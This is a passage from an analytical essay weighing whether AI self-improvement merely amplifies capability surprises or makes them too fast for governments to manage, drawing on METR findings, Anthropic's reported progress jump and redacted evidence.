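One reading of this case is that self-improvement amplifies surprises that would happen anyway. Slow institutions are surprised with or without it, and a single advance can shorten the warning just as much. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, a jump that Anthropic attributes to people. If a jump of that size came right after the first sign, only 2.2 of the 8 points would be left, which is less than two months at the old rate and a shorter warning than METR's main figure gives.

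The other reading is that self-improvement turns surprises that institutions can manage into ones they can't. A government can catch up after a single jump, but faster progress shortens every later warning too. If the pace stayed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, a government could solve the problem once by cutting its response time to three months. If the pace kept doubling every year, the same 8 points would take about three months at first, then six weeks, then about three weeks, which is too short for any government to rewrite its plans, pass laws and replace equipment.

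This second reading depends on acceleration causing further acceleration, as in the growth model with r above 1. One year of faster progress cannot establish that, especially when hiring and other human factors accounted for part of the speedup. The best evidence for it is METR's finding, summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year. But people still make the most important contributions to training, and Anthropic's difficulty in reviewing Claude's code shows how quickly a new limit can appear.

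The first reading better fits what has happened up to November 2026. AI has at most roughly halved the time one company takes to make a given amount of progress, and surprises had already occurred before that speedup. The second reading is a forecast about 2027 and after, and it could well turn out to be right. Both readings allow for strategic surprise without the loop, so neither makes the loop necessary. The second does support a narrower claim, that only the loop could produce surprises too fast for even a well-prepared government.

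Anthropic redacted the material on bottlenecks and future models, which is the evidence most likely to decide between them. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena it.
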